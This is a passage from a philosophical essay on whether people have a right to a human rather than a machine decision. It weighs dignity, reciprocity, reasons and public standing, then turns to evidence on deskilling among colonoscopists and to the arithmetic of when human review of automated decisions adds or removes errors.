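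Tamez and Symons argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that if human dignity is the inherent worth of every person, no technology can reduce it. They think AI can change only social dignity, the standing that people have through their roles, and they worry about what it will do to the standing of judges. So it is imprecise to say that the machine has made Carl worth less. This does not refute the argument from recognition, because Tamez and Symons accept that people can still fail to honour a worth that nobody can diminish. They say that we arguably do this when we leave elderly people to the care of robots, even if the robots make them more comfortable.

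Lawyers have tried to read the same idea into an existing right. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) ask whether it also guarantees a human judge. They argue that courts should interpret the article in the light of human dignity, that dignity includes protection from dehumanisation, and that this "thicker" reading strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the judicial process. They identify the risks that a judicial AI may not hear people and that people may go without human judgment or empathy. A machine that takes in Carl's statement and responds to it removes much of the first risk. The second is close to the point in dispute, because someone who doubts that Carl needs a human judge also doubts that going without one dehumanises him.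 The fair-trial argument therefore needs a philosophical argument to support it.

Recognition respect supports a right that Carl may waive, because the respect is for him and he may have good reason to decline it. *Bearing the Moral Weight* would let people have an AI judge if they prefer one, and gives the example of someone whose country has a history of applying the law unfairly to people like them. The argument therefore supports giving Carl a human judge by default, so that he does not have to ask for one, and letting him opt out. A right to contest a machine's decision would give less, because no human would have borne the weight of the decision for people who do not appeal.

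### Judges who could be judged

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas starts from the rule of law, a value that seems to favour machines. In the narrow sense used there, it requires laws that are general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and it requires officials to follow those laws in practice. A machine does not take bribes or pass harsher sentences because a football team has lost, so it might well follow the laws better than human officials do.

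Tasioulas concludes that these requirements mainly serve respect for rational autonomy, which is the ability to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. Because the law on burglary was public, Carl could take the penalty into account before he broke the window. Tasioulas adds that the law respects this ability fully only if the official uses it too. A human judge commits herself to the legal system, to applying its rules faithfully, and to this sentence as the one they require. She could have withheld each commitment, so Carl can ask her to answer for it. A machine cannot step back and consider whether the law deserves its loyalty. Its correct decision therefore lacks reciprocity, a relationship in which two people guide their conduct by the same rules and each can hold the other to account.

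Tasioulas accepts that engineers and ministers answer for the machine, but distinguishes their responsibility from the judge's. They answer to everyone the system might affect, for results they often could not foresee, while a judge takes responsibility for her decision about Carl. If this difference matters, it explains why human judgment has to come after the particular person has appeared. Huq thought that without such an explanation, the right to a human decision might be merely an aesthetic preference.

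Tasioulas illustrates the idea with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves has learned by trial and error, prescribes without explanation and hurries off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares machine learning to the slaves' doctor. The comparison fits a risk score given without explanation well, but less so a machine that listens and explains, as this section assumes. For such a machine, the argument has to rest on commitment and answerability.

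A little evidence suggests that people care whether a human judges them. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes at second hand, reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas takes the offenders' preference as a sign of a real value, but they may care only about the result and hope that a human will be more lenient.

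The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a more political argument from reciprocity in a 2019 article on what they call role-reversible judgment. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be exposed to judgment. The judge who sentences Carl could one day stand trial for burglary under the same law, and so could a juror. A machine cannot go to prison, so it can never trade places with the people it judges. Like Tasioulas, they think this would matter even if the machine reached the same verdicts as a human would.

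But human judges and defendants often can't change places either. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is usually a citizen whom no court could deport, and the adult who sentences a fifteen-year-old will never face a youth court again. Either these hearings are wrong too, or equality does not require that this judge and this defendant could change places. Defenders can say that the judge might have been born abroad and was once fifteen, so she can at least imagine the other position. But if imagining it is enough, the people who wrote the machine's rules can do that too. If ministers, engineers and judges all face the same sentencing machine when they commit burglary, then everyone who judges others can also be judged, and the machine would be a tool that equals use on one another.

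Juries show how the two versions of the argument differ. Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, points out in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that juries give no reasons and that nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions. In Stern's view, they lack both the explanation and the reciprocity that Tasioulas values, yet the public accepts them. Tasioulas regards the jury as an attempt to widen reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens share in judging. Both are right, because a jury does not exchange reasons with Carl, but its members could easily have been in his place. Role reversal therefore explains the appeal of juries better than dialogue does, though dialogue is the better explanation of why we want a judge to write a judgment.

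The two versions also lead to different rights. If what matters is that someone answers to Carl, he can release that person from the duty, as people already do when they agree to private arbitration or plead guilty and give up a trial. If what matters is that no group judges without being open to judgment, other citizens have a stake in his choice. Suppose that defendants on remand, who cannot easily wait, accept the machine because it is quick, while those on bail hold out for a judge. Each has chosen freely, but the kind of justice people get now depends on whether they can wait. Role reversal therefore supports a reserved domain, at least in criminal courts. Neither version supports Denise's claim as easily, because Tasioulas is writing about judges who interpret the law, and an official who adds up points from a table commits herself to very little.

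### The right answer on the wrong basis

The third argument concerns how the machine arrives at its answer. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi imagines a creature that can predict, word for word, what any human judge would write, by studying which patterns of characters tend to follow which others in existing texts. A court appoints it as a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the creature's honest answer is that certain characters appear with certain regularity in certain documents. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away with a chuckle, because the creature has not even tried to show that he ought to pay.

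The creature's written judgment would contain excellent legal reasons, since a human judge's would have. But those reasons did not lead to the order. Afrouzi's argument can be set out as follows:

1. A legal decision has to rest on a rationale, meaning reasons of a kind that could justify it, even if they turn out not to.
2. AI systems reach their decisions through correlations in data.
3. A correlation is not a reason of that kind.
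4. AI systems therefore cannot make valid legal decisions in any legal system worth having.

The requirement applies only to decisions of this sort. If the creature replaced an economist who forecasts prices, nobody would mind, because the economist relies on correlations too. Most readers also would not mind if it wrote a critic's book review, since they do not need to know why the critic disliked the novel.

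The legal scholar Eugene Volokh rejects the first premise. He would accept an AI judge once its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human opinions do. Tasioulas quotes his principle that "what matters is the result, not the process". Afrouzi replies that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome in advance, and several outcomes would be defensible. An outcome is then right partly because it came from a procedure that decides on the basis of reasons. If Carl could properly get either two years or four, and the machine picks three for no legal reason, we cannot defend that sentence by pointing out that a clever lawyer could have argued for it.

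Real systems have reached correct results in this way. Tasioulas describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by relying heavily on whether there was snow in the picture. Another system, Lex Machina, apparently predicts the winners of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If Denise lost her claim because people with her postcode usually lose, she would have a serious grievance even if she was not entitled to the money.

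### Whether the objection still fits

It is much less clear that the second premise describes the systems a court would use now. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which resembles what Afrouzi's creature does. They then train it further, often by rewarding correct solutions to problems, and the model works through many written steps before it answers. When asked why Tom should pay, it cites the contract, but we still need to know whether the contract led to the answer.

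One can test this by changing the rule and leaving everything else the same. Suppose the rule in the file denies the benefit to anyone who can walk 200 metres, and the system refuses Denise. The tester changes 200 to 20, or substitutes a rule that no legislature has ever passed. If the decisions follow the rule through thousands of such changes, and stay the same when only the claimant's postcode changes, then the rule is determining them. A system that relied on something like the snow would fail. The test does not depend on the model's written explanation, which would not be enough because it may be plausible without being faithful.

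Afrouzi would object to a machine judge even if it judged well. The argument covers every technology that computes its output from data, including generative AI, and Afrouzi grants that such machines might be conscious or understand what they write. This makes the claim very strong, but it also makes it hard to see what a human judge has that the machine lacks, apart from a different mechanism. When critics object that human judgment rests on neurons, which have no understanding of law, Afrouzi answers that reasoning exists at a higher level than neurons and does not reduce to them. The same reply seems available to a defender of AI judges. If reasoning can arise from cells that do not reason, we need an argument for why it cannot arise from correlations. Afrouzi says that algorithms, unlike minds, reduce to the electrical events in their circuits, but this is the point in dispute.

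Paar (2026) argues more directly that AI lacks what a judge needs, including the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Paar regards these as differences in kind that better systems will not overcome. But we are assuming here that the machine finds and assesses facts well. The claim about justification then faces the same difficulty as Afrouzi's, because a system that cites the right rule, and would have decided differently under a different rule, has done much of what we ask of a judge who justifies a sentence.

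Tasioulas handles this possibility better by treating it as a separate question. Even if the legal justification did cause the machine's decision, Tasioulas says, nobody would have committed themselves to it. The right-reasons argument may therefore be strong against crude predictors but weak against systems that demonstrably follow rules, where its defenders would have to rely on reciprocity instead. The right-reasons argument never applied to simple programs that work through a published points table, because the rule in the table produces their results.

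Juries are also a problem here, and Afrouzi calls this the one objection that may still need an answer. Twelve jurors may have twelve different reasons, which nobody ever hears. One possible response is that each juror at least has a reason, even if it stays secret. Another is that juries settle facts, for which correlations are good enough. The second response would, surprisingly, allow machines to replace jurors but not judges, which Afrouzi says may not be a terrible outcome.

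This argument illustrates a warning made at an Oxford seminar on the right to a human decision, that the right may give us more than we expected. Afrouzi accepts that, if the argument is correct, many existing practices are wrong, such as when judges in many jurisdictions copy payment orders from a computer program into their judgments. Lawyers could challenge those orders on behalf of their clients. Many of the orders are for undisputed debts, and the creditors might not feel protected.

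If the argument works, it supports a domain reserved for human decisions. Carl cannot waive a defect in the validity of a judgment, just as he could not agree to be sentenced by a passer-by. Afrouzi also rejects the compromise of letting people appeal to a human, because everyone who lost would have grounds to appeal, and a judge who sincerely decided each case afresh would make the machine redundant. But in a private dispute, the parties' agreement can take the place of the reasons a court must have, so Tom and Chris may settle their quarrel by tossing a coin.

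### Acting in the public's name

The fourth argument began as an argument about private prisons. Alon Harel, a legal philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued with several co-authors that only public officials can perform some acts. On Harel's view, a company that locks Carl in a room for three years has not punished him in the public's name, even if it uses the same room and food as the state. Punishment condemns what he did, and only the community whose law he broke has the standing to condemn him. Israel's Supreme Court reached a related conclusion in 2009, when it struck down a law that would have created a privately run prison. The court did not wait to see whether the prisoners would be worse off there.

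On this account, whether someone acts for the public depends on whose judgment guides the act. An official speaks for the community when she sets aside her own view of what Carl deserves and defers to the community's view, within institutions that let elected politicians correct her. Applied to machines, the argument would be that software cannot speak for the community because it cannot defer. Deferring means setting aside one's own judgment, and a sentencing machine has no view of Carl to set aside. Its output might match what the community wants, but the community would not have acted. Tasioulas touches on the same thought when he describes the judge as answerable to the community in whose name she acts.

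A strong objection is that an instrument with no views of its own seems ideal for carrying out the public's judgment faithfully. This was Coglianese's case for automation, and Huq adds that fixing a machine's reasons in advance protects people against arbitrary treatment. Some public acts also need no official. The law made Carl an adult on his eighteenth birthday, in the public's name, without anyone having to think about him. If Parliament debated the sentencing machine, enacted it and reviewed it every year, the three-year sentence would look very much like the public's decision.

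Defenders can answer that applying a general law to a person is a further act. Parliament decided what punishment burglary deserves, but it did not condemn Carl. This seems right for condemnation, because people can condemn someone only by addressing them. It is less convincing for a benefit refusal, which is not a judgement of Denise's conduct. The argument therefore covers a small class of public acts, with criminal punishment at its centre, and does not apply to banks or employers, who do not act for the public. It also requires the decision-maker to be an official, not just a human, so it would be equally wrong for a contractor's employee to decide Carl's sentence by hand.

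Mercy is perhaps the clearest example of an act that seems to need an official. When a president pardons a prisoner, the community gives up a punishment it was entitled to impose. Huq thinks the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. Mercy has also become rare in human courts, so restricting algorithms would be an odd way to begin reviving it. But Tasioulas holds that judges can have a duty of mercy even if nobody has a right to receive it. If so, the state may still have to keep an official who can show mercy. A power to pardon would be enough, and it could be used after a machine had passed sentence. Tasioulas also notes that rules can be merciful, as when sentencing guidelines count repentance in an offender's favour, and a machine could apply such a rule.

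Carl cannot waive this requirement, because punishment is the public's act and not his. If only an official can punish in the public's name, Carl cannot choose to be sentenced by a machine, just as he could not choose to be sentenced by a security company. The argument leads to a domain of decisions reserved for officials, which the state owes to the political community and not to Carl.

### When the machine is the better judge

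So far we have assumed that the machine only matches a good official, which is generous to officials. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. A person whose life depends on the outcome may not care much whether the judge could in principle have been in her position.

Huq concludes that people can claim a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*. But when the human and the machine are equally good, a right to the better decision does not settle which of them should decide. Huq and Coglianese would presumably choose the cheaper one. That choice is correct only if how someone reaches a decision has no value of its own, and Tasioulas thinks this is obviously false. Most of us would want to choose our own spouse even if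 we reasonably believed that a parent or a government analyst would choose better.

The comparison shows that procedures can matter apart from their results, but not how much they matter in court. People exercise their own agency when they choose a partner, whereas Carl doesn't choose his sentence, whether a judge or a machine decides it. Tasioulas does not say how much accuracy or speed reciprocity is worth, and accepts that gains in either could outweigh it in particular areas of law. If officials cost nothing, even a small non-instrumental value would be enough to favour a human over a machine that judges equally well. But someone has to pay the 250 officials needed to make every refusal in Denise's office, and on the interest theory the value must be large enough to put taxpayers, and perhaps other claimants, under a duty to do so.

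Critics also accuse Tasioulas of comparing real machines with ideal judges. Tasioulas replies that human courts at least make explanation, answerability and reciprocity possible, and so give people something to hope for that a machine does not. Stern's example of courts captured by a government is a hard case for this reply. The reasons a judge writes down there may not be the ones that decided the case, and a machine might look like an improvement, though Stern adds that the same government could influence the machine. The possibility of a judge who answers to him does little for a defendant in such a country, and he might sensibly risk being judged by software that foreign experts had inspected.

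In an ordinary country, how these arguments weigh against accuracy depends on the kind of decision. Carl's sentence condemns him and takes away his liberty, and the law gives the judge real discretion. All four arguments have some force in his case, and a slightly higher error rate might be worth accepting to keep a human judge. Denise's refusal doesn't condemn her, and the official may be applying a table. If the machine would wrongly refuse fewer people like her, the reasons in this section are probably too weak to justify excluding it, though they may be strong enough to justify letting her choose to have the official decide her own case.

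## Do people lose the ability to decide when machines decide for them?

Letting Denise choose an official helps her only if the office still employs someone who can judge a disability claim. Suppose the machine has decided nearly every claim for ten years. The officials who used to do the work have retired, and their successors have seldom read a whole file. An official may then decide Denise's claim badly, because the machine worked well enough that no one had to learn how to judge claims. Some philosophers think this loss of ability would matter even if nobody ever needed the officials again.

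### Mill on custom and choice

The classic argument comes from the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that our powers of perception, judgment and moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice" and, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does something merely because it is customary makes no choice, and so doesn't exercise these powers. Mill also objects that a custom may rest on narrow or misinterpreted experience, or may be sound in general but wrong for someone with an unusual character or circumstances. His argument about exercising our powers, however, applies even to a good custom that suits the person who follows it.

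Following good advice from a machine resembles following a good custom. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job in a café, and does the same with every other decision, may stay out of trouble for life. Mill accepts that people could follow a good path without choosing it for themselves, but thinks it matters what kind of people we are as well as what we do.

Mill wrote that even if automatons in human form could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange men and women for them. He was objecting to replacing the people themselves, so the passage is not an early defence of human judges, though it can read like one. A society that let machines try cases and gave its judges other things to decide would not have made that exchange.

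Mill also limits the argument to matters that do not primarily concern other people. Denise is entitled to make her own mistake about the café job, but an official's decision on her claim mainly affects her, not him. Mill thinks that having to follow "rigid rules of justice" for the sake of others develops our concern for them. An official might therefore develop well by applying a strict rule to Denise, and Mill gives him no grounds for claiming more discretion over her income.

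### Judgment and the grounds of human rights

*AI and the Grounds for Human Rights* (Eisikovits, 2022) applies Mill's idea to work. Following Aristotle, Eisikovits holds that we get better at practical judgment, the ability to decide what to do in a particular situation, only by using it. Software increasingly decides whom to hire, who gets a loan and where to send the police, so the people who used to make these decisions get less practice. Eisikovits assumes for the sake of argument that the software will become fairer than they were, so the worry doesn't depend on biased software.

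On this account, the loss matters because several philosophers have used our capacity for choice to explain why we have human rights. Immanuel Kant thought people deserve respect because they can follow reason even against their own inclinations. This view of people is harder to believe when companies routinely predict and steer our choices. Mill thought basic liberties protect our freedom to live in our own way, whereas recommendation software draws on what we and others have already chosen. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a certain level of well-being, and so must claim rights to both. If machines leave people fewer occasions to form purposes, this argument has a weaker basis.

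Eisikovits does not infer a right to a human decision from any of this, and accepts that people who decide less at work may decide more in their leisure time. If rights depended on how much judgment someone actually exercises, a person with a brain injury would have fewer of them. The philosopher Claudio Corradetti, whose book Eisikovits discusses, raises a similar objection to Gewirth. It is safer to say that everyone has an interest in keeping the capacity to judge, and that human rights protect this interest among others. But when an official decides Denise's claim, the official exercises judgment and Denise does not, so the interest at stake in that decision is the official's.

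### Responsibility for a society

*Bearing the Moral Weight* extends the concern to citizens. It argues that people who hand over serious decisions degrade their own dignity as well as the dignity of the people they would have judged, because part of our agency comes from taking "effective responsibility" for ourselves and our society. The phrase is from the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracies begin to fail when people feel shut out and think their contribution makes no difference.

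The article also gives a more practical reason. Someone who has to apply a law to particular people keeps having to consider whether it is a good law. A judge who sends men like Carl to prison every month may come to doubt that burglary deserves three years, and may say so in public. If a machine passes the sentences, fewer people will have occasion to doubt the law.

It is hard to tell how far such detachment has gone. In a 2021 survey cited in the article, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. The article suggests that mistrust between people may partly explain this, in which case some of the detachment came before machines began making decisions for them.

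Mill made a related argument about whole peoples in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He called the idea that a good despot would provide the best government a "radical and most pernicious misconception", partly because people with no share in managing their common affairs become passive. A machine that decides benefits claims is hardly a despot while citizens set its threshold and can switch it off. But they need to know enough about disability claims to notice when the threshold is wrong, and they need someone to decide the claims if they do switch it off.

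### What happened to the colonoscopists

The best-known evidence on whether people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the share of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen on some days and was off on others.

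The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the doctors started using AI with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000. The share of unaided examinations in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was better than their unaided rate at the time but no better than their unaided rate before they had the software.

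Something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for American gastroenterologists, notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which affects how much they find. Zhou adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustments. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge.

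A Norwegian trial found no lasting change in how often doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more during a colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
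|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23 percent. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary. That would reassure an office that could give its officials a few months to recover, but not one that needed them to take over as soon as its software failed.

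Other studies are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of over 4,700 matched examinations at one centre, which followed its doctors for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. However, the team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI had improved the later unaided work of six doctors in Kraków. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill in only one study, the other Polish one.

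So skill loss is a reasonable worry, but these studies have not established it. They also test a much milder change than the one the philosophers fear, because all these doctors kept examining patients. In the Polish centres a doctor performed every examination, with or without the software, so if their skill did decline, it declined under an arrangement that would satisfy a right to a human decision. The remedy would have to be practice without the machine's help, which such a right does not guarantee.

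### How skills and values erode

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes how people might lose the ability to decide when machines decide for them. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own actions within a particular field, such as medicine or lending. To have this autonomy, she needs the competence to make informed judgments in that field, and the values she applies there must be authentically her own.

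Competence can suffer immediately, because AI systems seldom show signs that they are about to fail. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held his breath during a scan knows not to trust the image. An official looking at Denise's score has no such sign that Denise's case is unlike those the system was trained on, so the official cannot tell when to stop relying on the system and use her own judgement.

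Over the longer term, people get out of practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite interviews in which finance professionals said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work unaided. Another study found that auditors who had mostly worked with audit software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Some people may never acquire the skill. Students who had AI prompts gave their classmates better feedback, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the prompts stopped.

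Values may change without anyone noticing. In one experiment, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. They tended to adopt its opinion and still expressed it in a survey afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30 percent when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values cannot be authentic if the person cannot become aware of it, because she then cannot ask whether it fits who she is. They infer that small shifts could add up over years, though the experiments they cite measured effects only shortly afterwards. An official who works beside a harsh system might come to believe that people with good and bad days usually exaggerate, and think she had learned this from experience. She could still make decisions in the system's place, but she could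 not usefully check its decisions because she would share its bias.

The paper proposes several remedies:

- The system could warn users when a case differs greatly from its training data.
- People could do a separate task of their own instead of correcting the AI's work.
- They could regularly practise without the AI, as pilots do without their automation.
- Designers could add friction, meaning small obstacles that make users stop and reflect, and build systems that adapt to users' values.

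A Swedish breast-screening study illustrates the second remedy. One radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and either could send the woman for further tests. The arrangement saved labour and found more cancers, and the radiologist kept exercising her own judgement because she never saw the AI's answer. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the other remedies is thin. They also accept that some losses are harmless. Calculators have made most of us worse at mental arithmetic, but they hardly ever fail, and their serious errors are easy to spot.

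### Whose case is it to practise on?

Delegating decisions can also give people more room for judgment. Denise might gladly let software handle her forms if that left her good mornings free for a choir or her sister's children. Eisikovits describes a radiologist who reads fewer scans and can use the time to decide which patients need her most. But employers buy such systems largely to save on wages, and Eisikovits expects a few other radiologists to lose their jobs for each one who makes larger decisions. Whether delegation frees people therefore depends on who gets the time it saves. Mill's argument supports letting people choose which decisions to keep, so it doesn't easily justify making a claimant wait for an official he doesn't want.

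An official who loses the ability to judge cases has lost something valuable, and she may have taken the job in order to use it. That does not entitle her to decide Denise's case. A trainee surgeon needs patients to practise on, but that need does not entitle her to operate on anyone. We let trainees operate, under a senior surgeon's supervision, because future patients will need surgeons. On the interest theory of rights, the official's interest might give her employer a duty to provide worthwhile work, but Denise cannot base a right of her own on it. She benefits from living in a country with competent officials, but they could stay competent by deciding her neighbour's claim.

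Officials can also practise without putting claimants at risk. Every year, the office could give each official a batch of closed files with the outcomes hidden, and discuss the answers afterwards. *Bearing the Moral Weight* suggests the objection that nobody takes responsibility for a decision when nothing depends on it. Exercises might preserve the skill but not the agency that comes from answering for a real result.

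Giving officials a small number of real cases would answer most of this objection. On the earlier figures, 20 officials could decide 16,000 of the 400,000 claims each year. If they wrongly refused two more claimants in every hundred than the machine, as imagined earlier, this would cause 320 extra wrongful refusals. The office could avoid these by having the machine decide the same claims separately and paying whenever either the official or the machine approved, much as in the Swedish screening study. It would then pay some people who did not qualify, but no claimant would lose money to keep an official in practice.

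### A duty to keep people able to decide

Although the argument from skill does not give Denise a right to a human decision, it may support a duty on the institutions that use machines:

1. An institution that exercises power through a machine must be able to find out whether the machine decides well, and to stop using it.
2. For this it needs some people who can decide such cases themselves.
3. People lose that ability, or never acquire it, without practice.
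4. The institution therefore has a duty to keep enough people in practice.

The second premise is truer of some decisions than others. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can examine the tissue a doctor removes, and later cancers reveal some of the growths that everyone missed, so a hospital can test its software without relying only on a doctor's eye. No laboratory test can establish that Denise is too ill to work, so somebody has to judge. If everyone qualified to judge learned the job from the machine's past decisions, they will tend to agree with the machine. Human competence is therefore most important as a check where people disagree about what counts as a correct answer. The best evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, which is not such a field, though its doctors still need the skill when the software fails.

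An institution also needs people to take its decisions back. If the contractor went bankrupt, or Parliament voted to end automated decisions, the office would need 500 officials. It could not keep that many idle in reserve, but a few dozen who regularly decided claims could handle the urgent ones and train the rest. Without them, a vote to switch the machine off would stop people's payments, and ministers would have a strong reason to ignore the vote.

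The third premise is uncertain, as the colonoscopy studies show. But the precaution is fairly cheap, and an office that waits for proof may have nobody left to train new staff. I don't expect the same duty to cover every skill that software replaces, because an office can usually replace a tool such as a calculator if it fails.

The office owes this duty to the public, which has to live with the machine and may one day want to replace it. The office owes it to Denise only if she has a right, on other grounds, to contest the decision or opt out. That right would then require the office to keep capable reviewers.

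The three forms of the right would keep officials in practice to different degrees. A right to contest refusals would give 50 officials plenty of work if claimants contested 40,000 a year, but the officials would never see an ordinary successful claim and might lose their sense of what one looks like. An opt-out would bring in more varied cases, though perhaps fewer each year as people got used to the machine. A reserved domain would give officials far more practice than they need to stay competent, but it might be the wrong kind. Officials who consult an AI before every decision, or add up points from a table, could still lose the ability to judge unaided.

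For most decisions, then, people need to decide only some of the cases to stay competent. The exceptions are decisions too rare to share out. A constitutional court that hears sixty appeals a year could not give fifty to a machine and expect its judges to stay in practice on the other ten. Choosing a threshold for disability benefit is rarer still, and citizens cannot practise it on closed files, because nobody is responsible for the result of a mock vote. Parliament could leave Denise's claim to a machine, but its members would still have to argue about the threshold themselves.

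## Do human decision-makers reduce errors, and do they really decide?

It would be easier to justify keeping a few officials practised at making decisions if they also caught the machine's mistakes. Many people who want a human decision probably assume that they would. Denise, for example, wants the right answer and imagines that an official who read her file would reach it. But accuracy is an instrumental reason for the right, so it holds only if officials reduce errors, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they don't.

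### Discretion and the sentencing guidelines

The US Supreme Court has often described fair procedure as a way to minimise mistakes. But Huq points out that the Court has avoided giving each person a right to a correct decision, even in reviews of death sentences. People can expect only a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases. That standard favours human officials if they make fewer mistakes overall than machines, but Huq thinks machines usually make fewer at tasks that both can do. In one study of domestic violence cases that Huq cites, about 20 percent of the defendants whom judges released offended again, and following a machine's forecasts could have halved that share. Huq limits this claim to prediction, accepting that the tools of 2020 were poor at working out causes and unsuited to moral questions.

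Huq's main example of human judgment making things worse comes from the federal courts. Sentencing guidelines used to bind federal judges and worked like a very simple algorithm, giving a range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that judges did not have to follow them. One later study found that the differences between judges had doubled, so a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge might spend six more months in prison. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concludes that the added discretion "may well have done more harm than good".

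*Booker* is better evidence about consistency than about accuracy, because there is no record of the correct sentences to compare with those judges imposed. If a sentencing table is too harsh, judges who all follow it will be consistent but wrong. Huq concedes that we cannot call a disparity unwarranted without some view of why we punish. But it is hard to think of a good reason for the racial disparities among defendants with similar crimes and records.

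Predictions of reoffending are easier to check because researchers can later find out who was arrested. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers changed the risk levels that a statistical tool had assigned. In both, the changes made the predictions less accurate.

### How careful reviewers can add errors

In a hypothetical example, a machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 800 wrong. Officials then review every decision. They correct 400 of the machine's errors, but they also overturn 460 of its 9,200 correct decisions, which is only 5 percent. Their review therefore increases the total number of errors from 800 to 860.

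Now suppose that the officials review only the 1,000 cases that claimants appeal, and that the machine got 300 of those wrong. The same officials correct 150 errors and add 35.

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Claims wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 460 | 860 |
| 1,000 appeals | 150 | 35 | 685 |

The general condition is simple to derive. Let *e* be the share of the reviewed decisions that the machine got wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. For each decision reviewed, the officials remove *e × c* errors on average and add *(1 − e) × f*. Review therefore reduces errors only when

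*e × c > (1 − e) × f*

When the officials review everything, they correct the machine's mistake in 4 percent of cases (0.08 × 0.5) and overturn a right decision in 4.6 percent (0.92 × 0.05), so they do slightly more harm than good. Among the appeals, they correct a mistake in 15 percent of cases and overturn a right decision in 3.5 percent. Review by officials of this quality helps only if the machine got more than about 9 percent of the reviewed cases wrong.

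The condition also becomes harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine were wrong in only 2 percent of cases, officials who still caught half its errors would reduce errors overall only if they wrongly overturned fewer than about one in a hundred of its correct decisions. A reviewer who prevented many errors with a crude system could therefore add errors with a more accurate one, even if she were just as skilled as before.

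The value of a right to contest depends on who appeals. In the example, people who received wrong decisions are much more likely to appeal than others, though 500 of them never do. Huq doubts that this pattern is usual and expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict appeals better than the merits of the case do. If the 1,000 people who appealed were typical of all claimants, the machine would have got only 80 of their claims wrong, and the officials would correct 40 errors and introduce 46 new ones. A right to contest therefore works best when claimants can tell whether the machine has made a mistake, which is a practical reason to give them their file and an honest explanation.

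The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but a legislature does not have to. If only refused claimants can appeal, every new mistake the officials make is a payment to someone who does not qualify. Huq warns that the money could have gone to someone in need. Still, losing an income they are entitled to usually harms a person more than an undeserved payment harms the public. If a wrongful refusal counts as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the same officials do more good than harm once about 5 percent of the machine's refusals they review are wrong.

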